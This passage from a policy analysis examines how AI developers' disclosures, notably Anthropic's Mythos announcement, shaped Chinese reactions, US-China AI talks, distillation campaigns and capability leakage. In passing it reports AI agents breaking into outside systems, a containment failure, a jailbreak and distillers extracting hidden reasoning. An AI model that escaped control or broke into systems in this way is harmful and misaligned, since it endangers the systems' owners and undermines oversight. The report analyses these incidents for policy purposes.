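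Anthropic disclosed that a capability existed, roughly how strong it was, and one way in which containment had failed. It published almost nothing about how it had built the model, except to say that some of the cyber skills had emerged from general improvements and not from deliberate training. This doesn't tell a rival's engineers how to build the model, but it suggests that they can expect similar skills if they keep improving their general models. It also makes it harder to reassure a foreign government, because evidence that a laboratory has no programme for building a model skilled at cyberattacks means little if the laboratory can produce one without trying to.

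### The first reactions in China

Chinese readers mostly believed Anthropic's claims. ChinaTalk found slightly grudging esteem for the company and few people loudly doubting it, even though Anthropic does not officially offer its models in China and some people there call Claude "anti-China AI". GeekPark, a Chinese outlet covering technology start-ups, published a pseudonymous defence of Anthropic's decision to announce the model without releasing it. The writer argued that people would defend themselves only if the threat was public knowledge, but that releasing the capability could set off a catastrophe.

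The magazine X.PIN interviewed an anonymous security researcher, who joked that if everything in Anthropic's technical post was true, half the profession should give up. The researcher then said more calmly that the flaws were not yet the kind that would empty people's Alipay accounts, but that the model lowered the skill an attacker needed and it was sensible to let large companies check their own systems first.

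Founder Park, a sister publication of GeekPark for entrepreneurs, was more suspicious. It imagined Anthropic selling protection to companies that shared its values, in order of how much they paid. It also predicted that if the best models were no longer sold publicly, trailing laboratories would be unable to distil them and would struggle even to learn how they worked. A company that describes a model but keeps it off the market leaks far less to its rivals than one that sells access, however detailed the description.

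Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC objected most strongly to the exclusion. Chinese banks, power companies, hospitals and government offices run much of the same open-source software in which Mythos had found serious flaws. Glasswing partners could learn of those flaws and repair them quickly, while Chinese companies would have to find them on their own and would stay exposed for longer. The analysts also expected state-backed attacks on China to become more efficient as capabilities like Mythos's spread.

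IDC has a commercial reason to stress the danger, since it advises the companies that would pay to reduce it. Still, its argument is the most specific of the early reactions, and anyone could check its main premise, that Chinese infrastructure depends on the affected software. It is less clear how widely others shared IDC's argument, because ChinaTalk selected a handful of pieces for English-speaking readers and did not try to measure opinion. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6 produced the first-draft translations.

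These writers were responding both to Anthropic's frightening description and to the exclusion of Chinese defenders. The description might have worried them less if Chinese defenders had received the same warnings about flaws as American ones. If Anthropic had supplied its partners without saying anything publicly, Chinese companies would have been just as exposed without knowing it.

### An emergency channel, and a think tank's complaint

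About five weeks after the announcement, the Los Angeles Times reported quiet discussions about reviving talks on an emergency channel for AI. The report appeared on 11 May 2026, two days before President Trump began a state visit to Beijing. Officials told the newspaper that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had prompted the discussions. A senior American official told reporters anonymously that the White House wanted a channel like those it had with China on other sensitive subjects, but had not decided how formal it should be.

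Those officials could speak directly about alarm in Washington, but their account of alarm in Beijing was second-hand, and it suited them to present the channel as something both sides wanted. One named source, Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, supports part of their account. He said he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the AI talks, found it uninterested, and then saw that change within a few weeks. Sullivan has his own policy to defend, but his description is consistent with Mythos having startled the administration.

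According to the Los Angeles Times, President Xi seemed serious about a channel with the United States when the two countries discussed AI risks at Woodside, California, in 2023. But four people who attended the follow-up meeting in Switzerland in 2024 told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Later that year, in Peru, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

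Daniel Remler, who took part in the Swiss talks for the State Department, thought that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". According to the newspaper, Beijing has won concessions in earlier negotiations by pleading weakness. Matt Sheehan, who studies China at the Carnegie Endowment, described an American suspicion that China's public focus on practical applications might hide a programme to build more general AI. American disclosures cannot show whether such a programme exists, because they contain nothing about Chinese laboratories.

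After the visit, Beijing confirmed that China and the US would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) said that both powers were worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs. Rivals can discuss that more easily than the threats they pose to each other. Ten days after the visit, a Fudan University commentary (2026) said the meeting had helped move AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks.

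Li Yan, the most prominent Chinese analyst to write about Mythos in English, was much less friendly. Li directs the president's office at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state think tank in Beijing. *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026), published on 4 June, is more about power than software.

 

Li argued that Anthropic had created an "exclusive AI club" by giving the model to the American and British governments and a few large companies. Li concluded that China needed technology it controlled itself, because a blockade on models, computing power and standards would gravely threaten its security. Li also argued that if American companies could decide alone who received such a system, China could present its own approach to governing AI as the more responsible one.

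Li is an official at a state institute writing for foreigners, so Li's argument is good evidence of what Beijing wants them to hear but poor evidence of what its leaders privately fear. It follows Chinese positions on technological self-reliance and American monopoly that predate Mythos by years. It is still informative that Li accepted Anthropic's claims as true but described its decision to withhold the model as a way to keep a lead, making little of the safety reasons Anthropic gave.

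### The reported fear of a weapon

In August, The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* relayed a Bloomberg report, based on people familiar with the matter, that Chinese officials privately feared the United States could turn Mythos into an offensive cyber weapon. They also resented that Anthropic denied China access even for ordinary use. They were preparing responses in case Washington acted first, including sanctions and adding American AI companies to a list of restricted entities. Since Anthropic does not operate in China, a penalty would have had little effect on it.

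This report is the most direct evidence of alarm inside the government, but its sources are anonymous and may have been officials, advisers or business people who had spoken to officials. The timing is another reason for caution. Xi was due in the United States on 24 September, and a government entering talks can gain from signalling that it feels threatened and has countermeasures ready. But the report did not entirely suit Beijing, because it showed a government that promotes open AI to the world worrying about a closed American model.

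Even if the report is accurate, it does not isolate the effect of the April announcement, because officials had other reasons to be afraid in August. The American government had cut off all foreign access to Mythos in June, according to The Next Web. Anthropic had also moved on from the preview to Mythos 5, and OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra.

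### The September summit

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on the weekend before the summit. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reported that Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent described the aim as moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. The Chinese state news agency said only that the two men had discussed issues relating to AI.

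Bessent went further in describing the agreement. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported his account of a formal channel that included an emergency hotline and was meant to address risks such as runaway agents. On 24 September, a New York Times reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether China had agreed to the hotline. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, referred the reporter to China's earlier statement and to the responsible departments, according to Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026).

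The United States and China reached an agreement on AI at that week's summit but described it in different terms. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported a White House claim that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but Chinese accounts kept the older term. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) said the two countries had agreed to a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

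Four days after declining to confirm the hotline, Guo said China was ready to keep talking to the United States through the intergovernmental dialogue on AI. He described this as part of a wider approach that gives the United Nations the central role, as Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reported. Beijing thus publicly accepted the dialogue, but it was slower and vaguer than Washington about what the dialogue would do.

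An incident channel, through which two governments warn each other of serious AI incidents, needs rules about what counts as serious. Analysts who spoke to VOA, the American state broadcaster, in October disagreed about where to start. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks that use AI.

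Under Triolo's threshold, the channel would carry more messages, including reports of break-ins that did little damage. Each message would reveal to the other side something about which laboratory had lost control and how. Chan's threshold would reveal less, but the warning might come only after the damage. Triolo also pointed out that each government would first have to require its own companies to report incidents, which American federal law does not do. He thought the channel would survive only if it protected sensitive information well enough.

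### Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries, in the next stage, to exchange practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue was also meant to prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. These aims are typical of confidence-building measures, and an exchange of testing practices would cover some of the same ground as system cards.

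Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Global Times is part of the Chinese Communist Party's press, so it is a reliable source for the wording Beijing approved. The statement is far from the dismissiveness American delegates remembered from Switzerland, although a leader's general remark commits China to less than a concession by negotiators would.

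Bessent again claimed more than Beijing confirmed. He told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control but no limits on military systems. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found no explanation from either government of how the understanding would work.

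Over these months, Bessent has repeatedly announced agreements, after which the Chinese side has confirmed a looser version or said nothing specific. He may be describing private commitments that Beijing prefers not to publish, or overstating them for an American audience. The Chinese text is better evidence of what China has accepted, but the difference between the two accounts remains unsettled.

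The dialogue was due to meet after the leaders had gone home. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese newspaper report, gave the date as 27 November and said that officials were preparing the round within the framework of the trade talks. It isn't clear from press coverage whether the round took place or what it produced, so only the announcement of the November launch is confirmed so far. Holding the dialogue within the trade talks may help because tariff officials already know each other and can meet often, but a dispute over chips could also interrupt the exchange of safety information.

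### Liu Chong's request

Liu Chong, another CICIR analyst, has made a narrower request than Li. He wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing their models' risks, without sharing core technology or parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training). He also favours a shared vocabulary for describing risk.

Liu accepts that disclosure should not hand over know-how, a point American officials care about, so his request is more useful to negotiators than a general complaint about monopoly. It also suits the country that is behind, because that country learns more from the leader's risk reports than the leader learns from its reports, and Liu asks the Americans to go first. Liu works for a state institute, so his proposal may reflect what some officials would like, but it does not commit the government.

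Liu's distinction protects developers mainly against competitors who want to copy a model. It would still let a company reveal which products have unpatched flaws, so protecting against spies and saboteurs would require a separate rule.

Anthropic's April announcement came close to what Liu asks for. It described a danger, reported a containment failure and kept the model's parameters private. The hostile reading by Li, of the same institute, suggests that risk disclosure alone may not reassure a Chinese audience when the company also decides who may use the model to defend themselves.

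### Alarm, talks or domestic effort

There is some evidence that the disclosure alarmed China, that it brought the two governments to talk, and that it spurred Chinese efforts to catch up. All three could be true, since an alarmed government might well open a hotline and spend more on its own models in the same year. But many other events in 2026 could have had the same effects.

| When | What else happened | What it could explain without the Mythos announcement |
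|---|---|---|
| From April | American accusations that Chinese firms distil American models, and later sanctions on Chinese start-ups | Hostility to Anthropic and plans for countermeasures |
| May | A state visit, during a truce on chips and rare earths | Willingness to talk about AI among many other subjects |
| June | Washington's ban on foreign access to Mythos | Resentment over access |
| From July | OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems | A channel for incidents involving runaway agents |
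| August and September | OpenAI's disclosures about Astra | Fear of AI as a cyber weapon |
| November | New American limits on remote access to advanced chips | Pressure for self-reliance |

There is good evidence that Chinese security specialists were alarmed, and it is plausible that officials were too. In April, IDC's analysts explained in detail, under their firm's name, why Mythos endangered Chinese infrastructure. The evidence about officials rests on the August report. Neither source shows that the disclosure caused more fear than discovery by other means would have. Some details that Chinese commentators discussed came from documents leaked through Fortune magazine, so the existence of a stronger model would probably have come out anyway.

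The order of events helps in evaluating the second reading. Officials were already discussing an emergency channel two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so the attack cannot have started the talks, though it may well have shaped them. By September the American proposal concerned incidents and runaway agents, and VOA's analysts connected it with the summer's break-ins. Mythos better explains why Washington became interested than why Beijing did, since China had already wanted a channel in 2023, while the Trump administration had not wanted one.

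An AI dialogue could plausibly have happened without Mythos. Trump and Xi met in May, September and November, and leaders need agreements to announce when they meet. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described how the two governments had also spent the six months before the May visit easing their trade conflict. Washington had relaxed controls on some AI chips, and Beijing had suspended controls on rare earths. However, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that formal AI talks with China had almost no support among American policymakers. If he was right, something had to overcome that resistance, and the officials themselves said it was Mythos.

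The evidence that Mythos spurred domestic effort is the weakest. Li and the IDC analysts called for independent capability, but neither pointed to a new budget, programme or order that followed the announcement. Chinese leaders had already been pursuing self-reliance in chips and software for years under pressure from export controls, and Beijing still regularly objects to those controls. On 1 December, the commerce ministry accused Washington of trying to suppress Chinese AI through its rules on remote computing (Global Times, *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*, 2026). Bessent has said that Chinese firms are ordering few of the American chips they are allowed to buy because they are building their own, but he did not connect this with Mythos.

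Chinese behaviour also fits the race models only in part. In those models, a laggard becomes more careful when the gap is wide enough, and Remler's account of despair suggests that some technologists saw such a gap. But Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said at a panel there that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If its leaders do believe that, the models predict less care. Nobody has published evidence that Chinese laboratories became more or less careful after April. The government reportedly responded by preparing sanctions, an option the models leave out.

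Several kinds of evidence could separate these explanations. Dated planning papers for the May visit would show whether AI was on the agenda before 7 April. If it was, the case for Mythos as the cause would be much weaker. Chinese participants in the talks could say which American model or incident their superiors asked about. For domestic effort, budgets and procurement notices would be useful, especially those from banks, power companies and hospitals. If spending on AI tools for finding software flaws jumped soon after April and other AI spending did not rise similarly, that would point to Mythos, because export controls would have affected both.

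Comparing Chinese reactions to Astra and Mythos Preview could help show whether Chinese officials mainly fear the capability or resent being excluded from it, and would not require archival records. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity and released it to customers, whereas Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and kept it from the public. Astra should worry Chinese officials at least as much as Mythos Preview if they mainly fear the capability, and less if they mainly resent exclusion. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI released Astra only three weeks before the September summit, when Beijing wanted a good atmosphere, but it would still be worth comparing commentary on the two models from the same Chinese publications.

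The incident channel will provide more evidence if either government uses it. If the United States warned China about an escaped agent, and China responded more mildly than it did to a similar break-in without a warning, that change in conduct would show reassurance. The governments might keep such an exchange secret, and outsiders would then see only that no crisis had developed.

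## What rivals have gained from AI disclosures

Leakage is hard to trace because a rival can usually acquire a capability in several ways. A Chinese laboratory that matches an American advance may have read about it, paid for the product, hired someone who knew the method, stolen the method, or discovered it independently.

### How news of success guides research

A laboratory can test only some of its ideas, because each large test ties up scarce chips. News that another laboratory has succeeded changes which tests are worth running, even if the method stays secret.

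Suppose a laboratory can think of ten methods that might give its models a new ability. It estimates a 30% chance that one of them works, and considers each equally likely to be the one. Each test costs 1 unit, and success is worth 12 units. The first test has a 3% chance of success, so it is worth 0.36 units and the laboratory doesn't run it. Even after nine failures, the tenth test would be worth only 0.49 units.

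Then a competitor announces that it has the ability, and the laboratory concludes that one of its ten methods must work. Finding it takes 5.5 tests on average, so the search is now worth 6.5. If the announcement also narrows the candidates to three, the search takes two tests and is worth 10. With the full recipe, it takes one test and is worth 11. In this example, the announcement alone gives the laboratory more than half of what it would gain from full disclosure, and the recipe adds the least.

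The proportions would differ in a field where following a recipe takes skills learned only through practice. The laboratory could also wrongly conclude that one of its own methods works, since the competitor may have succeeded with chips the laboratory can't buy. Still, the example shows why Groves's critics thought the broad outline in the Smyth Report mattered more than the details he was guarding. It also shows a limit of secrecy, because a company that sells a model with a new ability reveals that ability even if it publishes nothing about it.

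### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

The best-documented case is OpenAI's release, on 12 September 2024, of a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Every leading developer now sells models of this kind.

In the post *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to improve o1's chain of thought, the working the model writes out before its answer. A graph showed accuracy in mathematics rising with more of this training and with more time to think. On the AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI published a few complete chains of thought as examples but withheld the training algorithm, the data and the reward. It also hid the chains of thought from users, giving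 competitive advantage as one reason.

A customer could have discovered some of this without the post, because the model paused and showed a summary of its reasoning, and OpenAI charged for the hidden text. But a customer could not have seen that reinforcement learning produced the ability, or that performance kept rising as OpenAI added computing power, so only those two facts count as leaked by the post.

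OpenAI did not disclose whether o1 searched through alternative lines of reasoning, or whether the company rewarded each step or only the final answer. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University and elsewhere published a roadmap for reproducing o1 that treated search as one of four essential components.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, previewed its own reasoning model 69 days after OpenAI previewed o1. On 20 January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1 with its weights, or parameters, and a paper on how it had trained the model. One version, R1-Zero, started from an ordinary language model and was trained with reinforcement learning alone. The training rewarded correct final answers in the required format and did not score the steps in between. R1-Zero's score on the AIME math exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. The full R1, which had several more training stages, scored 79.8%, against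 79.2% for the finished o1.

DeepSeek also reported that it had tried a form of tree search and a method that rewards individual steps, and that neither worked well at scale. OpenAI's post had pointed towards reinforcement learning but had not kept DeepSeek from trying these methods.

It is unclear how much the post contributed to R1. DeepSeek credited o1 with being first to improve answers by lengthening the chain of thought, and the short interval between the post and R1 suggests that the announcement at least helped DeepSeek decide where to concentrate its resources. But DeepSeek had published the reinforcement learning algorithm it used for R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, wrote after R1's release that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

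OpenAI also told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of distillation. In the version of its paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek denied deliberately copying OpenAI's outputs but acknowledged that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that American agencies repeated the accusation a year after OpenAI made it, claiming that a campaign running since late 2024 had contributed to the training of R1 and V3, the model R1 was built on. But most of the American models they listed as DeepSeek's targets, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after R1, so only the older GPT-4 variants on the list could have contributed to it.

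Hiring seems to have mattered less in this case. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of about 200 DeepSeek researchers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had some American affiliation. DeepSeek could still have hired a few well-informed people.

Most likely, OpenAI's disclosure about o1 and the product itself led DeepSeek to work on the right problem some months earlier than it otherwise would have, and DeepSeek already had most of the tools. Nobody can measure how many months it gained, because nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have done without o1.

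DeepSeek then disclosed far more than OpenAI had. Within days of its paper, a group at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model on a number puzzle for about $30. American companies could read the same paper. Rivals had needed months to follow up OpenAI's hint, but they were trying to build a model that could compete with o1, which is much harder than reproducing the effect on a puzzle.

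### Distillation and the products themselves

Distillers get their material from the product, by sending a model huge numbers of questions and collecting the answers. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reported such campaigns. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, Google described one that sent 100,000 queries to Gemini, and Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In written testimony to a House committee in April, Yusuf Mahmood said that Chinese companies used these methods to build models close to the leading ones without costly innovation. The testimony relied partly on a memo from OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in the matter.

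A week after that hearing, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology policy director, took up the accusation in a memo to federal agencies about "industrial-scale" campaigns, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. On 8 September the NSA (the American signals intelligence agency), the FBI and CISA (the government's cybersecurity agency) issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

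The agencies claimed that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. According to the summary in Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*, the companies gained access through the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers, resellers, shared subscriptions and proxy networks. These are all ways of using the product that don't depend on a system card.

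SecureWorld reported the agencies' claim that MiniMax had redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. DeepSeek allegedly got around hidden reasoning by asking models to narrate their thinking step by step, which would weaken the protection OpenAI chose for o1 in 2024. Moonshot allegedly used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Outputs from Fable 5 could have shaped only the last stages of K3's training, because Anthropic released Fable 5 in the second week of June and withdrew it within days, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July.

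The advisory has weaker evidence of the Chinese state's involvement. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that this does not mean the government directed them. SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state coordination in the document. Firmer evidence of a military benefit would matter more for reassurance and deterrence. Rozen and Vicens (2026), in *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology*, cite a Reuters report of 31 July that Chinese military researchers had trained domestic systems on the outputs of American models.

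China's foreign and commerce ministries both rejected the accusation, but their responses weren't fully consistent. The foreign ministry attributed the country's progress to self-reliance. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the commerce ministry called the claims groundless but also defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. The timing suited both governments' domestic audiences, since Xi was due in the United States two weeks later and Washington had made its April accusation just before Trump's trip to Beijing.

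Anthropic's September report has the most specific published numbers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) collected them, and the daily averages below are calculated from them.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
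| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

These are Anthropic's own attributions, and outsiders can't check them. They also measure traffic, and a laboratory might learn more from a million carefully chosen questions than from a hundred million careless ones. EconoTimes noted that the figures do not show how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that distillation limits Chinese progress, because a laboratory that copies its competitors' models can never get ahead of them. That holds for a laboratory that only distills, but the same companies also do research, as R1 showed.

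Withholding a report would not have prevented any of this distillation. Distillers need accounts, and they can find out which model is best by trying it. The remedies that seem to work are changes to the product. Anthropic reported in October that, in early results, new safeguards reduced the data distillers could harvest by 90% to 99%. If these results hold up, that one change to its service protected the company more than cutting pages from its system cards could have.

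The advisory may itself have leaked useful information to distillers. The agencies listed the account behaviour that identifies distillers and recommended that developers secretly give suspected ones worse answers. A distiller that reads this knows to spread its traffic more evenly and to compare answers across accounts. The agencies presumably judged that warning every developer and reseller was worth that risk.

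### Whether a Chinese group reached Mythos

There is much less evidence that a China-linked group accessed Claude Mythos. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to restrict Mythos, and its consumer version Fable 5, to American citizens, and Anthropic withdrew both from everyone. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one person familiar with the matter, who said the order came partly from suspicion of such access. He could not establish which group it was, how it got in or how the White House knew. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the order.

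Fortune (2026) summarised the same outlet's reporting a little differently, saying officials suspected that the group had used a jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, that Amazon had discovered. Amazon's warning concerned Fable 5, which anyone could buy, so a group with the jailbreak could have reached some of Mythos's abilities through a public product, without having to get past the list of partners approved to use Mythos itself.

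In April, members of an online forum on Discord gained unauthorised access to Mythos. One person whom Fortune (2026) interviewed concluded from this that China already had access too. The worry is reasonable, but the incident is not evidence that China gained access.

All these routes run through the model and the people allowed to use it. Anthropic's April announcement could have helped in one way, by alerting every intelligence service that Mythos was worth pursuing. But Fortune had already reported the model's existence before Anthropic was ready, after the company left details in a publicly accessible database. A quiet release to dozens of partners would probably have become known before long too.

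### Sites, power and sabotage

Outsiders learn about AI data centres mostly from documents unrelated to safety. Companies announce sites to please investors and local politicians, builders need permits, and utilities file plans for new power lines. In September 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five new American sites. Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps a public database of the largest sites, built from satellite photographs, permits and company statements.

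A data centre's power capacity is the most revealing figure. Each H100-type chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, so a 100-megawatt site can run about 70,000 of them. An analyst can then estimate the largest training run the site could support and use the construction schedule to estimate when it might start. The figure does not show what the chips are doing. A government that wanted to hide a site's location would have to restrict planning records and utility filings.

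The value of this information depends on whether states expect to sabotage each other's projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states should expect sabotage, because rivals would interfere with any state's bid for dominance through AI. Rivals might begin by covertly disrupting a training run and, in the extreme case, physically attack data centres. Since every state can foresee this, none should make the bid. They recommend building data centres far from cities, making clear what would provoke an attack, and using AI to inspect sites while exposing few secrets.

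This kind of deterrence depends on rivals being able to see each other's projects, because a state that cannot may panic and attack early, or fail to attack at all. But the same visibility also helps an attacker. A small calculation shows when visibility calms a rival and when it provokes one.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a probability $r$ that a project will become dangerous, in which case it would lose $D$ unless it stopped the project. Sabotage costs it $c$ in retaliation and other damage. It would succeed with probability $q_1$ now and $q_2$ later, when the rival will know whether the project is dangerous. Acting now costs $c + r(1-q_1)D$ on average. Waiting costs $r[c + (1-q_2)D]$, because the rival then attacks only if it has to. Waiting is better when

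$$q_1 - q_2 < \frac{c(1-r)}{rD}$$

If sabotage will be as easy later as it is now, the left-hand side is zero and the rival always prefers to wait. With $r=0.2$, $c=10$ and $D=100$, it waits if it expects its chance of success to fall by less than 0.4. At $r=0.5$, the limit is 0.1.

Accurate information about sites reassures a rival if the sites will stay exposed, but a rival that expects them to be hardened or hidden has a reason to attack sooner. Capability results matter through their effect on $r$. A developer that rates a model High for AI self-improvement, as OpenAI did with Astra's successor in November, could lower the threshold at which a frightened rival attacks, especially if it announces tighter security in the same document. Tighter security is still a good idea for other reasons, above all to stop theft, and few American officials would leave data centres exposed to reassure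 Beijing.

The calculation assumes that sabotage delays a project permanently and that the rival can tell later whether the project is dangerous. Either assumption could be wrong, because a developer could repair a site or restart a run elsewhere, and it is hard to judge danger from a system card.

No attack on an AI data centre or theft from an AI laboratory is publicly known to have used information that a developer had published about its safety work or its models. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, because intelligence services don't explain how they choose targets and victims often can't tell how they were chosen.

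The thefts of AI information that have become public came by routes other than disclosure between states. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for copying confidential files about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres while setting up a business in China. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and read employees' discussions of their technology. OpenAI believed the hacker had no ties to a foreign government.

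Foreign spies have also used AI products to attack other targets. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The group used the tool through accounts, so a less detailed system card would not have slowed it down.

Published counts of software flaws should be the easiest leaks to trace, since an attack on a named product leaves evidence. No public case links such an attack to a count from an AI developer. A count published before the flaws are patched exposes every user, but one published afterward endangers only those who have not updated. Fortune reported in April that Mozilla had used the Mythos preview to find and patch 271 flaws in Firefox.

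### Safety research that rivals could share

A developer that published only its safety research could still leak capability information, depending on the research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer, began as a way to make models do what people want, but it also turned erratic text generators into products people would pay for.

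Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four dangers of sharing technical AI safety research. Joint research might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, or help a rival more than one's own state. It might expose secrets outside AI, such as the weak points of a power grid that researchers study to estimate the risk of an AI attack. It might also let a partner plant a hidden flaw, or backdoor, in shared software.

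They apply these to four areas of work, and the pattern is roughly as follows.

| Area | Where sharing is fairly safe | Where it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about a system) | Proving facts both sides already know, such as the computing power used in a training run | Work that requires detailed knowledge of each other's chips or sites |
| Protocols (agreed procedures and standards) | Writing down what everyone already knows | Very specific rules that touch on national security |
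| Infrastructure (shared tools and computers) | Software for running tests | Shared clusters, which a partner could misuse or tamper with |
| Evaluations (measuring what a model can do) | Tests for bias or false statements | Tests of cyberattack skill, and techniques for drawing out a model's best performance |

They judge verification and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not rule out work on the other two. Their reason for caution about evaluations also applies to system cards. To find the worst a model can do, testers look for ways to make it perform better, and those methods also improve the model in ordinary use. For example, telling a model to think step by step once raised scores on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into products. A good test of a dangerous skill can also give a rival a way to measure its progress in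 developing that skill.

This suggests that developers can safely include a result and the general design of the test in a card, but should be more careful about describing how the testers got the model to do its best. But without knowing how hard the testers tried, outsiders can't judge whether a low score shows a weak model or half-hearted testing.

In the early 1960s the United States shared a safety technology with its Cold War enemy, the basic design of permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early links were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapon. Few AI safety tools can be separated so easily from the systems they protect. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that tests of monitoring and control systems are easier to separate than tests of the models themselves, because a better test of whether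 a monitor catches misbehaviour does little to make the model stronger. In the race models, however, a rival with better safeguards may feel free to take more risks.

A partner who helps design verification equipment could build in a way to cheat it. Bucknall and colleagues propose developing this equipment in the open, with large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw. Publishing more of this kind of research makes both sides safer.

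### How many months secrecy can buy

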